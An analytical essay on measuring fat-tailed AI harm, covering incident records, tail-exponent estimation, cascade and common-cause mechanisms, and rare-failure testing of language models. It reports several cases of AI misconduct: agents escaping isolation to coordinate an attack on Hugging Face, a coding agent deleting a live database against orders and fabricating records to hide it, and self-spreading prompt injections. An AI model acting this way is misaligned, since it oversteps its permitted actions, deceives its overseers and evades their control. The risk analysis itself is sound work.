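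The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, the OpenAI moderation series grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of the series to messages fell by about 12%. OpenAI may also have become better at detecting misuse, which would raise the count and hide a larger improvement. One year of data from one company is not enough to tell whether this happened.

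Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional but not definitive. They say that three yearly values are too few for a statistical trend and that the index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked. They also note that the ratio has no bearing on how losses are distributed. If frequency per use did fall by 80%, that would be good news about ordinary failures, but α would still be unknown.

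### Are the worst losses growing?

The same report argues that the largest losses from single incidents are rising. Its first example is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in its AI search feature that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026 the report lists cases over the unauthorised practice of law and a growing number of wrongful-death suits, and says each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

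These cases are weak evidence that the distribution of losses has changed. Several of the amounts are claims or guesses about settlements, and a court may award far less. Losses also seem to grow over the sequence partly because it covers only generative AI, which few people used before 2022. Vei and colleagues describe an earlier case, the Dutch welfare scandal, in which a risk-prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as fraudsters. That did far more harm than a chatbot giving the wrong refund policy.

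More incidents would also produce larger maxima, even if severity did not change. The incident index roughly doubled each year. If that growth had held from 2022 to 2026, there would have been 8 incidents in 2025 and 16 in 2026 for each one in 2022. If every loss came from the same distribution, the worst of these 25 would have a 16 in 25 chance of falling in 2026, and the worst of the nine from 2022 and 2025 would have an 8 in 9 chance of falling in 2025. The yearly maxima would then rise from 2022 to 2025 to 2026, as observed, 57% of the time, compared with 17% if all three years had the same number of incidents.

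Even a real increase in the largest loss wouldn't show that the tail had become fatter. If every loss became ten times as large because companies gave AI systems more valuable work, the largest loss would rise tenfold, but the tail index α would stay the same. An analyst would have to compare the largest losses with moderate ones from the same year to distinguish this from a fall in α, and no public record includes the loss amounts.

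Trout and colleagues' better argument is based on what AI systems can do. They cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which, without safeguards, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is evidence about possible losses that doesn't depend on a list of court cases. They conclude only that the tail could become heavy if people make little effort to control it.

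Insurance depends on pooling to reduce risk, but pooling increases the capital each firm needs if the tail is fat enough. Suppose ten firms have independent yearly losses with a tail exponent α of 0.7, the value for data breaches. The total loss that the pool has a given small probability of exceeding is 10^(1/0.7), or 27, times the corresponding loss for one firm. Each firm would therefore have to contribute 2.7 times as much capital as it would need alone. At α = 1.5, the pool needs only 4.6 times as much capital as one firm, so each firm contributes less than half of what it would need alone. In 2006, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin discussed models with α below 1, where the mean loss is infinite, for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures. Nobody has estimated α for AI losses, so an insurer can't yet tell which case applies.

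### What is wrong with the AI record

Missing incidents would have little effect on the estimated tail exponent if they were missing at random, because the exponent depends only on the relative numbers of large and larger losses. Edwards and colleagues make roughly this argument for breaches. Surveys suggest that between 60% and 89% of security incidents go unreported, but Edwards and colleagues see no obvious reason why those incidents should differ in size from reported ones.

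Larger AI losses are probably more likely to be reported, since the AI Incident Database relies on the press and on volunteers. Suppose a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the record. The recorded exponent is then lower than the true one by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so a true α of 1.5 would appear as 1.2. Companies could produce the opposite error by settling their largest losses in private, and Trout and colleagues note that concern for reputation discourages firms from disclosing failures. Without knowing which effect is stronger, an analyst can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

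Automated records have their own distortions. OpenAI's moderation figures for 2024 include the bulk removal of "discoverable links" to ChatGPT conversations, which the company carried out after deciding to drop that feature. These removals made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues noticed this and excluded the removals, which would otherwise have made a change in product design look like a surge in harm.

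The lack of an agreed measure of AI use affects estimates of frequency more than estimates of severity. Trout and colleagues' measure of usage grew between 15-fold and 34-fold in two years, depending on which series they drop. Projections of next year's incidents will differ depending on whether they are based on users, tokens or spending. None of these measures distinguishes a chatbot that drafts a birthday message from an agent with access to a company's payments, although the possible losses are very different. An insurer with good records of its own customers could measure exposure better than the public can.

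Attribution to AI is uncertain at both ends of the severity scale. The tracker's category of automated systems is broad enough to include a 2018 incident that harmed the passengers and crew of an aeroplane, with a direct physical rating of 4. This is one of the more severe physical harms in the record, and whether it belongs in the tail depends on whether AI is defined to include flight automation. For the 567 incidents involving malicious actors, it is also unclear how much of the loss to attribute to AI. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal $10 million, the loss due to AI might be the whole sum, or only the amount beyond what an ordinary telephone call would have obtained.

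Analysts also have to decide what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues found four disputes that the litigation database had recorded twice, an error that is easy to correct. A harder case is a faulty model update that costs a thousand firms $1 million each. A database could record this as a thousand moderate losses or as one loss of $1 billion, and the second option gives the loss data a far fatter tail. The choice matters because, by the report's figures, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Insurers face the same problem when they write clauses defining which losses count as having a single cause.

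AI systems change faster than losses accumulate. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. An analyst who trusts only losses from the past two years needs 30 large ones to get even the wide interval in the earlier example. The whole tracker has ten incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm. Even if she knew the exact amount of each, and all had come from comparable systems, the standard error of α would be about 32% of the estimate. Court cases add to the delay, so a developer may withdraw a model before anyone knows what its failures cost.

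The breach record suggests that this problem may be less severe than it seems. Between 2000 and 2008 the internet changed greatly and the number of breaches rose sharply, yet Maillart and Sornette found no significant change in the distribution of breach sizes. The exponent may therefore stay the same through changes that make past frequencies useless. But they attribute the exponent to the sizes of organisations, which change slowly. The loss from an AI agent depends heavily on what people allow it to do, and a single software update can change that. The stability of breach sizes is only a reason to check whether the distribution of AI losses is also stable, by measuring losses over several generations of systems.

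### What a usable record would contain

Most of these defects have a remedy, though some of the remedies would require companies to disclose facts they now keep private.

| Field | Use in estimating the tail |
|---|---|
| Loss in dollars, deaths or another countable unit, with a low and a high estimate | Gives the ratios that Hill's formula requires |
| A stated level above which reporting is complete | Sets a threshold that reporting habits don't distort |
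| A common identifier for losses with the same cause | Lets analysts add up losses from one failure |
| System, version, permissions and safeguards | Shows which past losses are still comparable |
| Amount and type of use in the same period | Turns counts into rates |
| What the AI system contributed, and the evidence for it | Allows estimates under narrow and broad definitions |
| Whether the amount is alleged, settled or proven | Keeps claims apart from actual losses |
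| Dates of the failure, its discovery and the final settlement | Corrects for recent losses that are still growing |

Complete reporting of incidents above a stated size would probably help the most. The record could then omit every minor incident without making the tail estimate worse. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modeled on the American rules for cyber incidents at listed companies, and a voluntary, anonymous system for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to pool their claims in a shared database with a standard format. These proposals suit tail estimation, provided that the rules set a numerical threshold for "severe", because the threshold will vary between companies if each chooses its own.

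Near misses also belong in such a record, but in a separate field. An incident in which an AI agent almost deletes a hospital's files helps show how often such failures begin. But a near miss has no loss to enter in Hill's formula, and counting it as a small loss would make the tail look thinner than it is.

Companies that refuse to publish exact losses could publish ranges. If the five severity levels had fixed boundaries, each ten times the one below, an analyst could estimate α from the number of incidents at each level. At α = 1, thirty incidents sorted this way would give about as precise an estimate as twenty with exact amounts. The tracker's curators could adopt these boundaries for financial and physical harm without waiting for a new law, although someone would have to rate the existing incidents again.

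Even with better records, there would be few large AI losses to study at first. Until more occur, analysts who want to know whether AI losses have a fat tail have to ask what could make one loss a thousand times larger than another. Maillart and Sornette did this for data breaches when they traced breach sizes to the sizes of organisations.

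## Mechanisms that could give AI harms fat tails

Maillart and Sornette's explanation starts from an existing power law in the sizes of organisations. A power law can also arise from components that have no fat tails. The simplest example is exponential growth that stops at a random time.

### Growth that stops at a random time

Suppose an automated fraud doubles its takings every day until someone shuts it down. After t days the loss is e^(gt) times its starting size, where g is the growth rate, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per day for daily doubling. Suppose also that shutdowns happen at a constant rate λ, however long the fraud has been running, so that it survives for t days with probability e^(−λt). The loss grows more than x-fold only if the fraud survives for ln(x)/g days, so

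P(X > x) = e^(−λ·ln(x)/g) = x^(−λ/g).

This is an exact Pareto distribution with α = λ/g. Reed and Hughes (2002) derive it in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* and argue that the same mechanism explains power laws in incomes and in the sizes of cities and computer files.

| Average time to shutdown | α | Chance of growing 1,000-fold | Chance of growing a million-fold |
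|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.48 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 770 |
| 1 day | 1.4 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 450 million |
| Half a day | 2.9 | 1 in 450 million | 1 in 2 × 10^17 |

The mean loss is finite only if the average time to shutdown is less than 1.44 doubling times. Halving the doubling time lowers the exponent α as much as doubling the average time to shutdown. If the fraud doubled every four hours, an average shutdown time of half a day would give α = 0.48, the same as three days with daily doubling.

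Growth need not be steady. Reed and Hughes also let the growth rate fluctuate at random, with a volatility σ. The exponent α is then the positive solution s of

½σ²s² + (g − ½σ²)s − λ = 0,

where g is now the growth rate of the expected loss. With σ = 0.5, the exponent for a half-day response falls from 2.9 to 2.3. Fluctuations can't change whether the mean is finite, though, because s = 1 solves the equation exactly when λ = g, whatever the value of σ.

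Differences in response time between incidents are more dangerous. Suppose defenders stop 99% of frauds after an average of half a day and the other 1% after an average of three days. The overall average is still under 13 hours, but 1 in 2,800 frauds grows a thousandfold, compared with 1 in 450 million if defenders stopped all frauds after an average of half a day. A sample of forty frauds has a two in three chance of including none from the 1% that are stopped slowly.

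The closest match among AI harms is an attack that copies itself. Trout and colleagues describe prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) that spread from one agent to another. Researchers have so far demonstrated these only as proofs of concept, and none has persisted or caused a major loss. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates stopped growth with organisms that reproduce without resource constraints. A self-copying attack would likewise need a supply of targets that did not limit its growth. An attack that began with one machine and could infect a million would run out of targets after twenty doublings.

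### Failures that cause other failures

A harm can also spread through a cascade of failures, as when one agent makes a false report and several others act on it. Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If m is below 1, every cascade eventually ends, and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − m) failures, including the first. If m is above 1, some cascades never end unless they run out of systems to affect.

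Baró (2019), in *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes*, uses this model for earthquakes. When the number of direct follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), the probability that a cascade contains exactly K failures is roughly proportional to

K^(−3/2) · e^(−K(1−m)²/2).

The first factor is a power law whose survival function has exponent α = 0.5, a tail as fat as that for interstate wars. The second factor hardly matters for small cascades but makes very large ones exponentially rare. It starts to dominate at a cutoff of about 2/(1 − m)² failures. *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks* (2011) gives a more exact formula for the cutoff, which, with a misprinted sign corrected, is 1/(m − 1 − ln m).

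| m | Average cascade | Cutoff | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 60 |

Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the average cascade ten times larger and the cutoff about a hundred times larger. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012), a study of natural hazards, finds the same square in the formula when each event has at most two successors, so it isn't limited to the Poisson case.

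An analyst would struggle to measure m this precisely. Suppose she traces the consequences of 100 failures and finds that they directly caused 90 others. Her estimate of m is 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.09. The cutoff could then be as low as about 20 failures, or there could be no cutoff. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.99 would take more than 400 traced failures, and m would probably change while she collected them, because it rises whenever firms connect more agents to each other.

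How much the number of follow-on failures varies matters too. According to *Crossover Behaviour In Driven Cascades* (2013), the tail for large cascades depends only on the mean and variance of that number, provided the size of the system doesn't limit the cascades. But the variance can be infinite. In Baró's earthquake model, large earthquakes trigger far more aftershocks than small ones, so the number of direct aftershocks has a power-law tail. The total number of aftershocks then has a tail with the same exponent, even at m = 0.3. A network of AI agents could resemble this if a few agents give instructions to thousands of others.

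No evidence shows that m is close to 1 for AI systems. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) describes one model in which cascades in a very large system approach the m = 1 power law whatever values the parameters take. This result depends on the model's rules, which nobody has checked against AI deployments. Trout and colleagues give examples of errors feeding on each other. In one, from early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. The example shows that m is above zero, but not by how much.

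### Many copies of one model

Failures can also occur together without causing each other, because copies of one model share its defects. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the expected total loss is $10 million, and the chance of losing at least $30 million is about 1 in 5 million. Now suppose 800 of the firms are split equally among three providers, and these 800 fail only when their provider has a defect that affects all its customers. Each provider has a 1% chance per year of such a defect, which costs each customer $1 million. The expected total is still $10 million, but the chance of losing at least $30 million rises to about 3%, and a single defect costs about $267 million.

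This risk is severe, but its losses don't follow a power law. They cluster around one very large size, and they can't exceed $1 billion because there are only 1,000 firms. A power law would need shared components with widely varying numbers of users, from a plug-in with ten to a model with millions. If the number of users per component followed Zipf's law, and each component were equally likely to fail, total losses per failure would have α = 1. This is Maillart and Sornette's explanation, with components in place of organisations.

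Trout and colleagues list shared components at several levels. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, and one flaw in Salesforce's agent product exposed customer data at every firm using it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a week-old update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and reinforced some of their delusions. They also give reasons to expect fewer joint failures. Providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup is most useful in an outage, which everyone notices, and less useful when a model keeps working but gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

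The best-documented case of many agents misbehaving together comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation group, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been in contact for at least four hours quickly took part.

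An insurer who treated those 700 agents as 700 independent risks would have been badly wrong. The agents had much in common. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, names an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes about 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also influenced each other. Hundreds switched to the attack after one found a way in and another confirmed that it worked. The incident therefore combined a common cause with a cascade, and the investigation doesn't measure how much each contributed.

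The incident also cannot show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents in contact with each other had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and the attackers made up at most a few percent of all the agents launched. The incident does show that correlation can appear suddenly once agents are in contact, so an estimate based on isolated agents could miss it.

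It also shows why λ has to measure shutdowns, not warnings. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack faded only when many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

### Crossing a threshold

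In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes a different mechanism for a fat tail. A control parameter c, which could stand for computing power, degree of autonomy or intensity of attacks, varies at random. Below a critical value c*, the AI system stays near a safe state and causes no loss. Above c*, the system moves to a new state at distance x from the safe one, and the loss Y is x^p for some power p.

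According to Perrier's theorem, for large y, P(Y > y) equals the probability that c is at least c* + η(y), where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. This can't hold for finite losses, because the second probability approaches the chance of crossing the threshold c* at all, so every crossing would have to cause an infinite loss. Perrier also claims that the tail is "Pareto-like" if x follows a power of c − c*, but this depends on the sign of that power.

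Suppose first that x is proportional to (c − c*)^(−k), so that the jump is largest right at the threshold. A loss above y then requires c to fall in a narrow band just above c*, whose width is proportional to y^(−1/(kp)). If c is about equally likely to fall anywhere near c*, the loss has a Pareto tail with α = 1/(kp). At k = 0.5, α is 2 if the loss equals x and 1 if it equals x². This gives a fat tail without assuming one for c, but it requires the strange assumption that barely crossing the threshold does far more harm than crossing it by a wide margin.

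In Perrier's worked example, a standard form from catastrophe theory called the fold, x instead grows as the square root of c − c*, so harm is slight just above the threshold and huge only when c is far above it. The tail of the loss therefore comes from the tail of c. If the loss equals x², it has an exponential tail when c does, and a power-law tail with the same exponent when c has a power-law tail. Perrier obtains a generalized Pareto tail for the loss by assuming a suitable tail for c.

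The paper is short and theoretical, with no data or estimated parameters, and Perrier calls the meaning of the control parameter c open to debate. To use the model, an analyst would need a way to measure c, its distribution in deployed systems, the location of c*, and the harm at several distances beyond c*. Until someone measures these, the model is a reason to look for abrupt changes in behaviour, but it can't help an analyst choose between exponents.

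### Attackers choose their targets

A thief or saboteur can seek out the most valuable target, whereas an accident harms whoever is exposed. Suppose the value of potential targets has a Pareto tail with α = 1.5. A target chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth more than 100 times the threshold. An attacker who examines twenty targets and picks the most valuable has a 2% chance of finding one that large. Choosing among twenty targets raises the probability twentyfold but leaves the exponent at 1.5.

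Attackers can also change the exponent by favouring valuable targets. If a target's chance of being attacked is proportional to its value, α falls by 1, to 0.5 in this case, and 1 attack in 10 is aimed at a target worth over 100 times the threshold. Security can offset this, because more valuable targets, such as banks, tend to spend more on it. If the chance that an attack succeeds is inversely proportional to the target's value, the exponent for successful attacks returns to 1.5.

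AI could upset this balance by giving more attackers the necessary skill, since expensive defences partly rely on few attackers being good enough to beat them. Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and one such flaw exposes every machine that runs the software, including well-defended ones. The same ability helps defenders, and Anthropic initially restricted access so that they could patch their systems first. Many criminals also prefer a steady income from small thefts to one large theft that attracts the police. Misuse probably has a fatter tail than accidents of the same type, but how much fatter depends on security spending and attackers' motives, which the technology doesn't determine.

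### Why the tail may be thin

All of these mechanisms need special conditions, and ordinary engineering removes many of those conditions. A rate limit, for example, turns exponential growth into steady growth. Suppose a faulty agent can make at most 1,000 payments a day, and its owner notices and shuts it down at a constant rate, after three days on average. It can exceed 30,000 payments only if it runs for more than thirty days, which has a probability of 1 in 22,000. Each further 30,000 payments divides the probability by another 22,000. This is an exponential tail, even though the response is as slow as in the worst row of the first table.

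Human response can have the same effect without a technical limit. The power law depends on a constant shutdown rate, but a $10 million fraud attracts more attention than a $1,000 one. Suppose the shutdown rate for the doubling fraud starts at one in three days and then rises in proportion to the loss. The power law turns into an exponential:

P(X > x) = e^(−(λ/g)(x − 1)), with λ now the starting rate.

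The chance of twentyfold growth falls from about 1 in 4 to 1 in 9,300. This drop requires harm to become more visible as it grows, which is realistic for missing money but doubtful for a subtle error in medical advice.

Stopping every process after a fixed time also thins the tail. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) points out that randomly fluctuating growth has a lognormal distribution at any fixed time, and a power-law tail only when the stopping time is random. An operator who ended every agent's run after a week would limit a process that doubles daily to 128 times its starting size, provided nothing the agent started could outlive the run.

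Spending caps and access restrictions limit the losses each agent can directly cause, but only if software enforces them. Trout and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database after its user told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Even with enforced caps, losses can add up across agents. If each agent can spend at most $10,000, a defect shared by 100,000 agents can still cost $1 billion.

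In most everyday uses of AI, each person has a small and roughly fixed amount at stake. If 10 million people use a shopping assistant, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing $20 to a bad recommendation, the expected total loss is $2 million, with a standard deviation of about $6,000. A common cause could raise everyone's chance of an error at once, but even if every recommendation were bad, the total could not exceed $200 million, a hundred times the expected loss. Harms like these may add up to more than any disaster so far, but an analyst can estimate them from averages without worrying about the tail.

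A limited number of connected systems also shortens cascades, but it can make them cluster near the maximum size. In the 2010 cascade model, the power law holds only for cascades much smaller than the system. When failures spread easily enough, a second peak appears at very large sizes, because large cascades that would otherwise have continued all end after reaching most of the system. A curve fitted to the smaller cascades would therefore underestimate the chance of a near-total failure.

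The case for a thin tail is generally convincing for isolated chatbots and agents with small budgets. It weakens as agents become able to start other agents, write to shared systems or act faster than their supervisors can respond, because each of these abilities removes one of the limits on harm.

### Which mechanism applies to which harm

A single exponent for "AI harm" would therefore combine kinds of harm whose tails are very different. In a pooled record, common failures such as bad recommendations would determine the fit at low thresholds, while the largest losses would come from whichever kind has the fattest tail. The table lists the main kinds of harm separately and gives an observation that would support each mechanism.

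| Kind of harm | Mechanism | Main limit on size | Evidence that it is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to individual users | Independent errors | Amount at stake per user | Total harm stays nearly proportional to use |
| Faulty model update | Common cause | Number of users of the shared part | Many firms' losses start together and end when the provider withdraws the update |
| Self-copying attack | Stopped growth | Number of vulnerable systems | Size grows exponentially, and the shutdown rate doesn't rise with size |
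| Errors passed between agents | Cascade | Value of m, number of connected agents | Logs trace each failure to an earlier one, and m is close to 1 |
| Loss of control over a system as it gains autonomy or resources | Threshold | Unknown | Repeated tests show an abrupt change at the same measured level |
| Theft and sabotage | Choice of target | Security of valuable targets | Victims are richer than other organisations with the same weakness |

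An incident can belong in several rows. For example, a thief might release a self-copying attack that exploits a flaw in one provider's model, and the tail of the losses would depend on all three mechanisms.

An analyst can collect some of this evidence before any giant loss occurs. To estimate α for self-copying attacks, she needs their growth rate and how long defenders took to stop each one, and attacks that caused almost no damage are as informative as large ones. If she knew the growth rate, thirty stopping times would give α to within about 18%, the same precision as thirty exceedances in Hill's formula. She would still be extrapolating, because she must assume that defenders stop a large attack no faster than a small one. But security teams can test that assumption in drills, unlike an assumption about the shape of a fitted curve beyond its last data point.

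## Tests that measure rare failures in language models

Developers can produce some of the rare-event data that incident records lack, which is the best reason to doubt that rare AI failures are always impossible to measure. They can run a language model as often as they can afford to, whereas an insurer has to wait for losses. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, 300,000 test runs will produce about thirty examples before any customer sees one.

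### What a clean test proves

The simplest test runs the model n times and counts the failures. If each run fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. When no run fails, setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

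The argument that such tests cannot establish very low failure rates for software dates to two 1993 papers. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* reaches a similar conclusion and explains why such a low rate is desirable. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in thirty years.

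Language models are easier to test than flight computers. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so its failure rate per input has to be extremely low. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing time would fall to 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day in use and engineers could test it at ten inputs a second. A chatbot user also sends few queries, and a developer can test many copies of the model at once.

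The number of users cancels much of this advantage. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of failures in N uses is 3N/n, so a developer needs three times as many clean runs as uses to bring the bound down to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the same bound, a clean test of 1,000 queries is compatible with up to 3 million failures per billion queries.

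Fixing the failures that a test finds helps less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault that took longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can rule that out. Developers who retrain a model after it fails a test have the same problem, because the earlier runs without failures came from a different model.

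### Forecasting the worst query

A test that records only "failed" or "did not fail" discards information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set:

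1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that 1 query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability.

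The second step removes the ceiling of 1 on probabilities, much as Cirillo and Taleb's rescaling removes the ceiling on war deaths. The straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues base this assumption on the Gumbel family of extreme value theory.

Suppose the fitted line gives the top 1 in 100 queries an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again.

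| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that produces the behaviour about once in fifteen attempts.

However, the forecast uses only ten points, so the slope has a standard error of at least about 32%. In this example, changing the slope by one standard error in either direction moves the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 24. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

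### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would give one fixed harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p, where p is the measured probability, using all the test queries instead of only the ten with the highest probabilities.

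| Result | Straight line through the top ten | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method therefore usually works well but occasionally fails badly. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so in few of these misses can the method have forecast a negligible probability for a near certainty, or the reverse.

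The comparison is stronger evidence for fitting the tail separately than for any particular family of distributions. A lognormal for −ln p is the same as a normal distribution for the score, and the normal also belongs to the Gumbel family. The baseline did worse at least partly because the bulk of the queries determined its fit, and those queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a fixed level, in cases where the test set was expected to contain fewer than one such query. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 powers of ten for the straight line and 4.04 for the lognormal, so the lognormal was typically wrong by a factor of about 10,000. A modest error in the height of the tail produces a very large error in the number of queries above a given level.

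A third forecast was of the chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, at least one harmful answer will appear 63% of the time. With 1,000 test queries, the straight-line forecast was off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

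These results come from Anthropic models released in 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, so the accuracy for current models is unknown. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is a millionfold increase. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

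### Making rare outputs commoner

The probability of one fixed answer is easy to calculate, but a model can express the same dangerous information in many ways, so estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires sampling. When harm is rare, this takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration.

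The correction gives each harmful answer x a weight equal to its probability under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(x). The estimate from k answers is

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000 and the altered one 1 time in 10, and the alteration raises the probability of every harmful answer equally. Each harmful answer then counts as one-thousandth of an answer. Among 500 samples about 50 will be harmful, which gives the right estimate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 13%. With 500 samples from the original model, there is only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

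Real alterations don't raise the probability of every harmful answer equally. If the altered model gives a kind of answer much less often than the original does, that answer has a very large weight when it appears. The weights can then have a fat tail, and most estimates will be too low, as most sample means were in Salazar's simulations. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing an altered model that stays close to the original. In their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results.

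They checked these estimates against 10,000 plain samples for each query, which is enough only for fairly common failures. Even if a harmful answer appears ten times, the 95% interval for its probability runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. They left out queries whose plain samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their other estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small to verify by sampling.

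### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Plain sampling shows how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models (which anyone can download) 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test. The table shows how many requests produced a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next word, and how many did so at least once in 10,000 random samples.

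| Model | Single answer | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when tested on a single answer, but they differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples, so single-answer tests can't be used to rank models by how often they fail in rare cases.

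Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce harm in 10,000 samples even from a safe model. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B appeared to produce harm, which suggests that this judge made fewer mistakes. If false alarms were equally common for all models and requests, that result would limit their rate to at most about 1 in 50,000. False alarms can therefore explain only a small part of the results for the two Llama models and Qwen. They would still prevent anyone from measuring a failure rate of 1 in a million with this judge.

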